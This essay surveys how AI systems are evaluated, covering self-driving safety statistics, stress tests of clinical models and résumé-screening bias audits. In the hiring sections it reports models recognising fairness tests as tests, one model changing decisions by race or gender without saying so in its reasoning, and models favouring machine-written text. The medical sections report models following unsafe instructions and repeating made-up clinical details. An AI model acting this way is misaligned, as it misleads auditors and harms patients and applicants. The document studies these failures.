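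Earlier evidence counts for even less in a recent example. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. Given 90% confidence that summer is no riskier, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is riskier.

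### Near misses and simulation

One can also count events more common than deaths, such as disengagements. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, object that a company can keep this count low by testing on quiet roads. They also doubt that near misses predict crashes in the rare, difficult cases that matter most. Zhao and colleagues add that human test drivers probably become less able to intervene in time as the car improves, so a drop in disengagements could partly reflect dangers that the driver missed.

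Operational records can be misleading. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, it may have prevented one or reacted to nothing, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that record failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

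By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving, compared with just over 20 million driven on public roads. But a simulator that accurately predicts the crash rate of one version of the software may not do so for the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a new version that very occasionally does something odd and confuses the drivers around it. If nobody has modelled how people react to this, the simulated traffic will carry on as usual, without a crash. They conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving software. They work for Mobileye, a driving technology company, and were arguing for their own safety model. Their objection is strong when simulation is used to estimate a death rate, but much weaker when it is used to find faults.

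Testers can also choose difficult scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that testers have no sound rule for when to stop. However many scenarios a system passes, testers can't calculate its crash rate unless they know how often each kind occurs in traffic. Such tests may also find faults that would rarely cause a failure. In a study of large IBM systems, over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many faults like these may improve safety less than fixing a few common ones found by ordinary driving.

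### One bad frame is not a crash

A 5% error rate on an image test is not directly comparable with failure targets below one in a billion, although the National Academies committee calls the gap between them "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The error rate is per image, while such targets usually apply to an hour of operation. The image test also counts harmless mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of dog, and a car has many chances to detect the same pedestrian.

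Suppose a detector processes 10 frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 5% of them, but the car is in danger only after 10 misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of such a run would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. An hour contains 36,000 frames at which a run could start, so even with a pedestrian always in view, there would be about 3.5 dangerous runs per billion hours, which is close to the target.

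In practice, misses in neighbouring frames are correlated, because the frames show the same person in the same light. Suppose instead that the detector overlooks one pedestrian in 10,000 for the whole time they are in view, perhaps because they use a wheelchair. If the car meets 10 pedestrians in its path per hour, it will miss one every 1,000 hours on average, a million times more often than the target allows. The committee is probably right that the gap is large, but the 5% doesn't measure it. Measuring it would require counting the misses that last long enough to matter.

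### Redundancy and shared errors

Engineers often add a second channel to catch what the first one misses. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects something. How much the second channel helps depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first:

| Chance that the radar misses an obstacle the camera missed | Both miss |
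|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Certain (the same errors) | 1 in 10,000 |

If only a tenth of the camera's misses are shared, the second channel makes the car 10 times safer instead of 10,000 times.

Braking whenever either channel detects something also nearly doubles the false alarms, and sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore propose three systems that decide by majority. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability at most p and raises a false alarm with probability at most p. Suppose also that any two systems make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as they would by chance. Then

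chance of a dangerous error ≤ 6cp²

The factor of 6 comes from multiplying three possible pairs of systems by two kinds of error. If c = 1, an hourly target of one in a billion requires p to be about 1.3 in 100,000. Testing each system separately then takes on the order of 100,000 hours of driving data instead of a billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect c to be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, but cameras are more likely to miss an object, while lidar is more likely to detect one that isn't there. This is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of c. If a tenth of each system's errors coincided with errors in each of the others, the limit would rise to nearly 8 in a million, more than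 7,000 times the target. To measure c directly, testers would have to count coinciding errors, which are as rare as the failures the method was meant to avoid counting.

Jackson and colleagues also think that a second, different implementation adds less confidence than people often assume. They propose a monitor small enough to verify mathematically. The main software must supply sensor readings, such as laser reflections showing a clear path, as evidence that its next action is safe, and the monitor only checks this evidence. Safety then still depends on the sensors, but no longer on the complex software that interprets the scene.

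### When an error is too expensive to risk

The acceptable chance of error depends on how much loss an error causes. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and referring the case to a person causes a loss of 5. If the chance of error is q, answering causes an average loss of 1,000 × q. This is less than 5 only when q is below 0.5%, so a system with a 1% chance of error should still refer the case. If a wrong answer caused a loss of only 50, the system could answer whenever q was below 10%.

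In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 9,000 are easy, with a 0.1% chance of error each, and 1,000 are hard, with a 5% chance. If each error costs 1,000 and each referral costs 5, a system that answers every case makes 59 errors on average, which cost 59,000. Referring every case costs 50,000. Answering the easy cases and referring the hard ones costs 14,000 on average, with 9,000 from errors and 5,000 from referrals.

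This calculation assumes people make no mistakes on the referred cases. If they are wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from each referral is 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 25, and the system should answer whenever q is below 2.5%. The calculation also assumes the system's estimate of q is right, but by the 3/n rule, testers would need about 600 answers without a mistake to confirm an error rate below 0.5%.

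The result also depends on whose losses one counts. An employer with 400 applicants may lose little by wrongly rejecting a good one, because others are nearly as good, so automatic rejection can seem to do little harm. But the rejected applicant suffers most of the harm and would want a much lower threshold.

### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

Suppose a diagnostic tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of patients have the condition it is meant to find. Out of 10,000 patients, it flags 180 of the 200 who have the condition and 980 of the 9,800 who don't. Only 180 of the 1,160 alerts are true, or about 15%. In general,

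share of true alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. With a prevalence of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be true. For half the alerts to be true at 2% prevalence, the tool would need a specificity of about 98.2%.

Such a tool may still be worth using. Suppose that missing a patient costs 1,000, and that a check costs 5 and always finds the condition. Checking nobody costs 200,000, and checking everybody costs 50,000. Checking only the flagged patients costs 5,800, plus 20,000 for the 20 patients the tool misses, for a total of 25,800. However, that total depends on staff responding to every alert, even though about 85% are false. If they ignored a third of the alerts at random, 80 patients would be missed instead of 20, and the total would rise to about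 84,000, far more than the cost of checking everybody.

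## Tests of driving and clinical models on unusual inputs

Rare driving failures can take hundreds of millions of miles to appear, so researchers also construct unusual cases. Typically they change only one detail of a case and compare the system's answers before and after. For example, if a medical model predicts that a patient will survive but changes its prediction when only the patient's recorded race changes, the symptoms and test results can't explain the difference. Some models give different answers to the same input, so careful researchers run each version several times.

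This kind of research began with adversarial images, such as the school bus example that AlexNet misclassified. More recent tests tend to use situations that could plausibly occur on a road or in a hospital.

A single clear failure proves that a model has a weakness, but it doesn't show how often the weakness matters, because the researchers chose the case. If they try 1,000 alterations and keep only the ten that fooled the model, the failure rate on those ten will be 100%. The error rate in actual use also depends on how common unusual cases are, whereas most stress tests measure only the error rates on ordinary and unusual cases. If a model is wrong about 10% of ordinary cases and 55% of unusual ones, its overall error rate is 10.45% when 1% of cases are unusual, but 19% when 20% are.

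### A driving test for open-source software

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source Level 4 driving system that many researchers use. They ran the tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, and in a simulated copy of it.

The researchers' first test resembles a driving licence exam with 14 skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in. For that skill, they took 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and ranked possible situations by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out situations beyond what human drivers had managed and sampled most heavily from the most dangerous of the rest. Autoware drove each case three times in simulation and failed the skill if it collided in any run.

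Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. The other eight varied widely:

| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| An oncoming car enters Autoware's lane | 71% |
| Another car turns left across its path | 56% |
| Another car merges into a roundabout | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 32% |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turns right | 3% |
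| Autoware turns left without a protected signal | 3% |

Most of the cases were designed to be dangerous, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary traffic. In 150 runs at a crosswalk, Autoware never hit anyone, and it usually waited several seconds longer than necessary before driving on. The researchers bypassed its cameras and other sensors and gave it the exact position of every road user, so its failures with pedestrians away from the crosswalk came from wrong decisions, not from failing to detect them.

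The second test covered whole trips. Liu and colleagues simulated traffic in which human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real Michigan figure of 3.00. Most laps in such traffic would be uneventful, so they made the other drivers behave dangerously much more often than real drivers do, and corrected for this afterwards. For example, if drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often in the simulation as in reality, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps, some of which ended early in a crash, they estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate.

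This method does better than most stress tests because it accounts for how common each danger is. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' objection to simulators still applies, because simulated drivers that crash into each other at a realistic rate may not react realistically to a self-driving car.

Some of the failures also had causes other than machine learning. In one small roundabout, Autoware stopped permanently if another car entered at a particular position, because recalculating its path triggered an error. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. At an intersection, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn to yield to a car facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights. It also kept driving when it had the right of way, even if another driver clearly wasn't going to stop. An engineer can find and fix such mistakes without retraining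 a network. The tests are therefore better evidence that constructed cases uncover hidden faults than that learned systems in particular are unsafe.

The results also do not describe commercial fleets. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware largely because it is available to researchers, and they acknowledge that it may not match systems like Waymo's. They also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software on the real track. The Tesla had to use its own sensors to detect a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk, two situations in which Autoware often crashed. It passed all ten cases, but that is a small sample. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row.

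The test conditions were also mild, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, daylight, and sunny or cloudy weather. Because Autoware received everyone's position directly, the results don't show whether a car can recognise a pedestrian at night, in fog or wearing a carnival costume. Liu and colleagues suggest adding simulated sensor data to future tests, which would then at least include a learned system interpreting images.

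### Exam questions without the familiar answer

Language models now do very well on medical exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models released between July 2024 and July 2026 on 3,076 questions from four public collections. Every model scored above the 60% pass mark on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the best two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, got 94.7% right. A model can score this high by reasoning about the patient, but also by recognising the right answer among the choices or by remembering the questions, which are widely available online.

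Removing the answer that a model might recognise is one way to separate these explanations. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 licensing exam questions and replaced the correct choice with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions in which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. The patient details stayed the same, so a model that reasons its way to the answer should be able to reject the remaining choices.

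All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. These were the only two models tested that were designed to reason at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because the test had only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

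Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of pattern matching. That probably explains part of it, but the new questions may also be harder for anyone. A test-taker can choose the best of four answers just by comparing them, but choosing "none of the others" requires enough confidence to reject the other three. No physicians took the altered test, so we can't tell how much their scores would have dropped. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) similarly found that accuracy dropped substantially when a question had no correct answer and the model should have abstained.

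Nananukul and Kejriwal went further and removed the answer choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, with the largest drops for the two models specialised in medicine. Random guessing accounts for only about 6 of the 31 points, since a model that knew 76% of the answers and guessed the rest among four choices would score about 82%. Some questions also make little sense without their choices, especially those that ask "which of the following" is true. Even so, doctors don't get a list of four possible diagnoses with each patient, and the gap is large enough to make exam scores a poor estimate of how often a model would find the right diagnosis unaided.

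The same experiment gives less support to the idea that models simply remember the exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, which suggests they had seen at least some of the questions before. But accuracy stayed high on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, and one would expect it to fall there if memory explained most of the high scores. This isn't conclusive, because a model may have seen a question that it can't reconstruct.

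### Questions that lead experts and models astray

Another approach is to write new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. In one, a patient on a blood thinner has symptoms that would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, but the question says the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible. Another concerns a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual advice to measure again and suggested using a special forehead cuff, a device that doesn't exist.

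Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. Most others scored below 50%, and several did no better than chance. Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and used the agreement between answers as a measure of confidence. The models were overconfident and often repeated the same wrong answer.

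These questions were hard for people too. Kim and colleagues picked out 20 questions, each of which a majority of the five physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on those 20, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is unfair to the physicians because it uses only questions that most of them missed. However, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on these questions as on the whole test. This suggests that the questions physicians found hard were not especially hard for the model, although 20 questions are too few to be sure.

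The 14-point gap doesn't mean that physicians are better at medicine in general, because Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to exploit a suspected weakness in language models. Most of the models also date from 2024, and newer ones may have learned to handle many of these questions, particularly since the questions are now public.

### Details that should not change the answer

Some tests keep the medical facts the same and change something that arguably shouldn't matter. MedGuard, a collection of 1,000 questions by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, the University of Virginia and elsewhere, includes 100 such comparisons. In half of them the model predicts whether a patient will die, and in the other half it predicts healthcare costs. The researchers changed only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity and counted an answer as correct if it stayed the same.

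According to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), 16 models averaged only 0.11 out of 1 on consistency across races, and none scored above 0.5. Five medical experts answered 200 of the MedGuard questions and did better than the average of four selected models, especially in fairness and resisting manipulation. An earlier version of the study, *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), names the four as GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Meditron-70B, which are all more than two years old.

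A prediction can change with a patient's demographic details and still be accurate. Women live longer than men on average, so an accurate model of mortality might give a man and a woman with the same records different risks. Average costs also differ between groups, sometimes because one group gets less care than it needs. MedGuard counts every such difference as a failure, which makes sense as a rule about fairness but not always as a measure of accuracy. The low scores do show that these models' predictions depend heavily on demographic details, so a hospital would have to decide which differences to accept. Employers face the same problem with names and other details on résumés.

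Advertising is a clearer example, because an advertisement contains no information about the patient. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. When a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug appeared with the case, the models chose that drug in 47.6% of answers, up from 35%. About one answer in eight therefore changed for a non-medical reason, though the changed answers were not necessarily all bad, since more than one drug may suit a patient.

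### False information and unsafe instructions

A model that summarises medical records can repeat the mistakes in them. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave six popular models 300 cases containing made-up diseases, lab values or symptoms (Medical Economics, 2025). Without safeguards, models repeated or elaborated on the made-up details in up to 83% of cases. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* warns that a model may treat a made-up recommendation in a hospital discharge note as standard care, because it responds more to how confidently a claim is worded than to whether it is correct.

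A larger Mount Sinai-led study, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, tested how models respond when told to take an unsafe action. The researchers gave 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 601 cases with a choice between safe and potentially harmful actions (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). In some runs, they added a brief reminder to check the request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety. With the reminder, potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

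The study collected more than 10 million answers, but from only 601 cases. Of these, 501 were variations on 50 templates, and the other 100 came from a database of hospital records. The answers therefore give a precise picture of how the models handle these cases, but don't show how they would handle different ones. When the researchers ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, the model's answers stayed in the same category in only 80.4% of the groups of ten. Some of the remaining groups contained both safe and potentially harmful answers, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

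The reminder takes little effort to add and clearly helped, but 10.1% of choices were still potentially harmful. Nordqvist notes that the researchers call their work a proof of concept and don't offer that figure as an estimate of risk in hospitals. The problem would seldom arise with clinicians who rarely give unsafe instructions.

In the 2024 version of MedGuard, Yang and colleagues gave the models the same safety guidelines as the physicians, including instructions to treat patients with respect and protect their information, and found almost no effect. A reminder to question unsafe orders may have worked better for the Mount Sinai team because it addressed exactly the mistake they measured, whereas a general instruction to behave well doesn't help a model understand a question in Chinese or notice that it has given two patients different risks. If so, reminders are useful mainly against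 failures that somebody has already identified.

### Hard cases on which an AI system beat physicians

The strongest result in favour of medical AI also comes from unusual cases. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of MAI-DxO in *Science*. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis.

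Microsoft's medical diagnosis tool, MAI-DxO, was tested on 304 of the hardest teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed 83% of them correctly, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. General physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

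The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that in the first version of the study, from 2025, MAI-DxO scored 85% and 21 physicians scored 19.9%. Those physicians couldn't use search engines or textbooks or ask colleagues. The later comparison allowed reference materials, which made it fairer and narrowed the gap from 65 percentage points to 47. Specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, but neither took part, so it is unclear how MAI-DxO would compare with them.

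The journal's cases are public, so the underlying models may have read some of them during training. This is less likely for the emergency cases, which come from hospital data, and the system still led by 33 points on those. The choice of physicians alone can't explain so large a lead. The result is strong evidence that such a system can outperform generalists at diagnosis when information is available on request. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation didn't establish whether patients would do better, which would have to be tested in trials on real wards.

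### How both kinds of result can be true

One reason is that the models differ. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models rather than from the panel. Bedi, Kim and the MedGuard team mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier, so some of the weaknesses they found have probably shrunk. But those weaknesses may not all have disappeared, since Nananukul and Kejriwal found a large drop in a test that included models from 2026.

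A case that is rare in hospitals may also be well covered in text. A doctor may never see a disease that affects one person in a million, but medical journals may describe it in hundreds of articles that a language model can learn from. Hardly anyone writes about taking the blood pressure of a missing arm, because any doctor can see the problem. The cases used to test MAI-DxO were rare in hospitals but resembled a kind of text that models learn from, while Kim and colleagues looked for situations that are rare in text. A high score on the MAI-DxO cases is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle such situations.

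An average can hide poor performance on unusual cases. Suppose the model from the start of this section, which gets 90% of ordinary cases and 45% of unusual ones right, is compared with a doctor who gets 75% and 70% right. If 1% of cases are unusual, the model gets 89.55% right overall and the doctor 74.95%, even though the doctor is far better on the unusual cases. The doctor does better overall only if more than 37.5% of cases are unusual.

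If 10% of cases were unusual, a hospital that gave the ordinary cases to the model and the unusual ones to the doctor would get 88% right, compared with 85.5% for the model alone and 74.5% for the doctor alone. But the hospital would need a way to recognise the unusual cases, and the models that Kim and colleagues tested were overconfident on the kind of case they should have passed to the doctor.

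## Experiments with altered résumés

Economists changed one detail of a job application and compared the responses years before anyone tried this on a language model. In a correspondence experiment, researchers invent applicants with equivalent qualifications, give them different names and apply to real employers. If one kind of name gets fewer callbacks over thousands of applications, employers must be reacting to the names or to something they associate with the names, such as income.

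Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known American experiment in 2004, using job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names got callbacks about 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer, as Gao, Jiang and Yan report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

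An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so these researchers had to vary the applications and compare averages. A language model normally keeps no memory of previous requests, so researchers can give it résumés that are identical except for the name and see whether its decision changes.

### An early test of three ranking models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. These models turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things, so an employer can use them to rank résumés by similarity to a job advertisement. They took 554 résumés and 571 advertisements from nine occupations and added names associated with different racial and gender groups to the résumés. For each model and occupation, they selected the 10% of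 résumés most similar to each advertisement and checked whether each group appeared equally often.

White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in every test. These percentages show how often a difference was significant, so they don't measure how much a Black applicant's chances fell.

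The result for race also depended on which names the researchers chose. To mirror the US population, they first used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they used White names that were as common as the Black ones, Black names were ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models seem to respond partly to how common a name is. An applicant whose unusual name lowers their ranking is still at a disadvantage, but the 85.1% result is weak evidence of a fixed preference for White people.

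### Newer models often favour the opposite groups

Gao and colleagues asked 14 chat models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it invited only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. This gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, is somewhat larger than the 1.6-point gap among human employers.

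Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference between Black and White names. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports similar gender results from two other audits. In one, nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions, and in the other, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

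Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training developers use to make models behave acceptably overcorrected for bias. This is plausible but untested, and their evidence of how models behaved before the overcorrection comes from a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear race or gender gap, so the overcorrection may already be shrinking.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no difference in how five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, treated different groups. They planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. About two of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they applied a stricter one, and no comparison met it. In hiring, candidates with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names,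 and shortlisting rates differed by about 0.2 percentage points. But the hiring tests used only 12 basic profiles, and small differences could have gone undetected.

Models can also recognise this kind of test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one résumé under different names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on disguised tests, in which models ranked four résumés of different quality, and rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each level of quality.

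### The direction depends on the task

A model that seems neutral in a simple test may not be neutral in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling models not to discriminate nearly eliminated gaps in interview rates by race and gender in a simple test. When they kept those instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, one open model's gap went from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

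These gaps were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its reasoning. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result doesn't rule out similar gaps in newer models.

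Removing names from résumés doesn't fully prevent bias. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, some models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models given anonymised résumés with subtle cultural clues tended to rank Indian and Malay candidates lowest. When models scored candidates and drew up a shortlist, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. When models compared candidates directly, men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but below them among Indian and Malay candidates.

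Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models what salary the applicant should earn. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. Some of this gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. With identical adjectives, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Men earn more than women on average, so the models may partly be predicting what employers pay, but an employer who used these estimates to set salaries would still perpetuate the gap.

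| Audit | What the model did | Race or ethnicity favoured | Gender favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked résumés by similarity to a job advertisement | White, but Black with equally common names | Men |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answered yes or no | White | Men |
| Gao and colleagues, newer models | Answered yes or no | Black or neither | Mostly women |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chose whom to interview, given company details | Black | Women |
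| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rated, shortlisted and ranked | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| *Small Changes, Big Impact* | Scored or compared anonymised résumés | Indian and Malay candidates tended to rank lowest | Men when scoring, mixed when comparing |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated a salary | Varied between models | Men |

The studies used different models, names and résumés, so differences in the task can't explain every disagreement between them. But they give strong evidence against any general claim that language models favour men, women, or applicants of a particular race. An employer would have to test the model with the prompt it intends to use, and test again after changing either.

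### Instability that favours no group

A hiring model can treat groups equally and still make arbitrary decisions. Suppose a tool passes 30% of applicants by lottery. Men and women would pass equally often, so the tool would do well in a comparison of groups, but it would be useless for finding good employees. Conversely, a tool could give perfectly consistent answers and still reject every woman.

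Vohra and Ravikiran measured the effect of an arbitrary factor, the order in which a prompt lists candidates. In rankings of four, the first candidate listed finished 0.11 places higher on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender in the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A position effect need not favour any group, but it could if an employer listed applicants alphabetically, because the first letters of surnames differ between ethnic groups.

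Adding a name to a résumé can also change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. Adding either a male or a female name lowered an underqualified applicant's score from one model and raised a well-qualified applicant's score from another. A test that compared only male and female names could miss both effects.

Other irrelevant features include the length of the résumé and the format of the request. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé down to a name and job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. The whole increase came from tests that favoured women. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear change when models had to submit their decisions through a software function instead of as text.

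Their test of wording shows how easily an audit can go wrong. Two rewritten instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants relative to White ones by 0.32 points, but the two groups had different applications in that part of the experiment. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to about 0.01 points.

### A preference for machine-written text

Applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use them to read those résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested how models judge summaries they wrote themselves. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one for the same applicant and picked the stronger.

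Most models strongly preferred their own summaries to those written by people. After adjusting for measurable features of writing quality, Xu and colleagues estimated the bias at 67% to 82% for the major models. The bias is the difference between the chances of picking each summary, so 82% means that the model picks its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Linguistic measures can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them.

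They then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 10% of applicants who wrote their own résumés made the shortlist, about 12% to 16% of those who used the employer's model would. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the models in the experiment were given only the résumé summaries, whereas a real screening tool would also process the applicant's work history.

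"Self-preference" may not be the best name for all of these biases. GPT-4o had one of the strongest biases against human writing but did not consistently prefer its own summaries to those of other models, so it seems to have favoured machine-written text in general. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge applications written by eleven, for ten jobs with 50 candidates each. The judges largely agreed on which models wrote the best applications, regardless of the candidates' qualifications, and also favoured their own writing. Pagan and colleagues trace both patterns to features of style that the judges reward or penalise.

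This bias is systematic, but it doesn't depend on the applicant's race or gender, so an audit that changes only names would miss it. It could still widen gaps between groups if some groups use AI writing tools less, or use models whose writing the judging models score lower. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference for machine over human writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé or by combining several models' votes.

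### What a selection rate ratio establishes

Employers can also compare how often real applicants from different groups pass a screen. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 300 men and 210 women pass. The pass rates are 30% and 21%, so the selection rate ratio is 21/30 = 0.70. Under the US four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign that a hiring procedure may disadvantage a group.

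The ratio shows that outcomes differ, but not why. The men may have had more relevant experience, or the screen may have penalised career breaks, which are more common among women. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes this kind of analysis as a statistical method for measuring differences, not a separate theory of discrimination. An employer can defend a procedure with a low ratio by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

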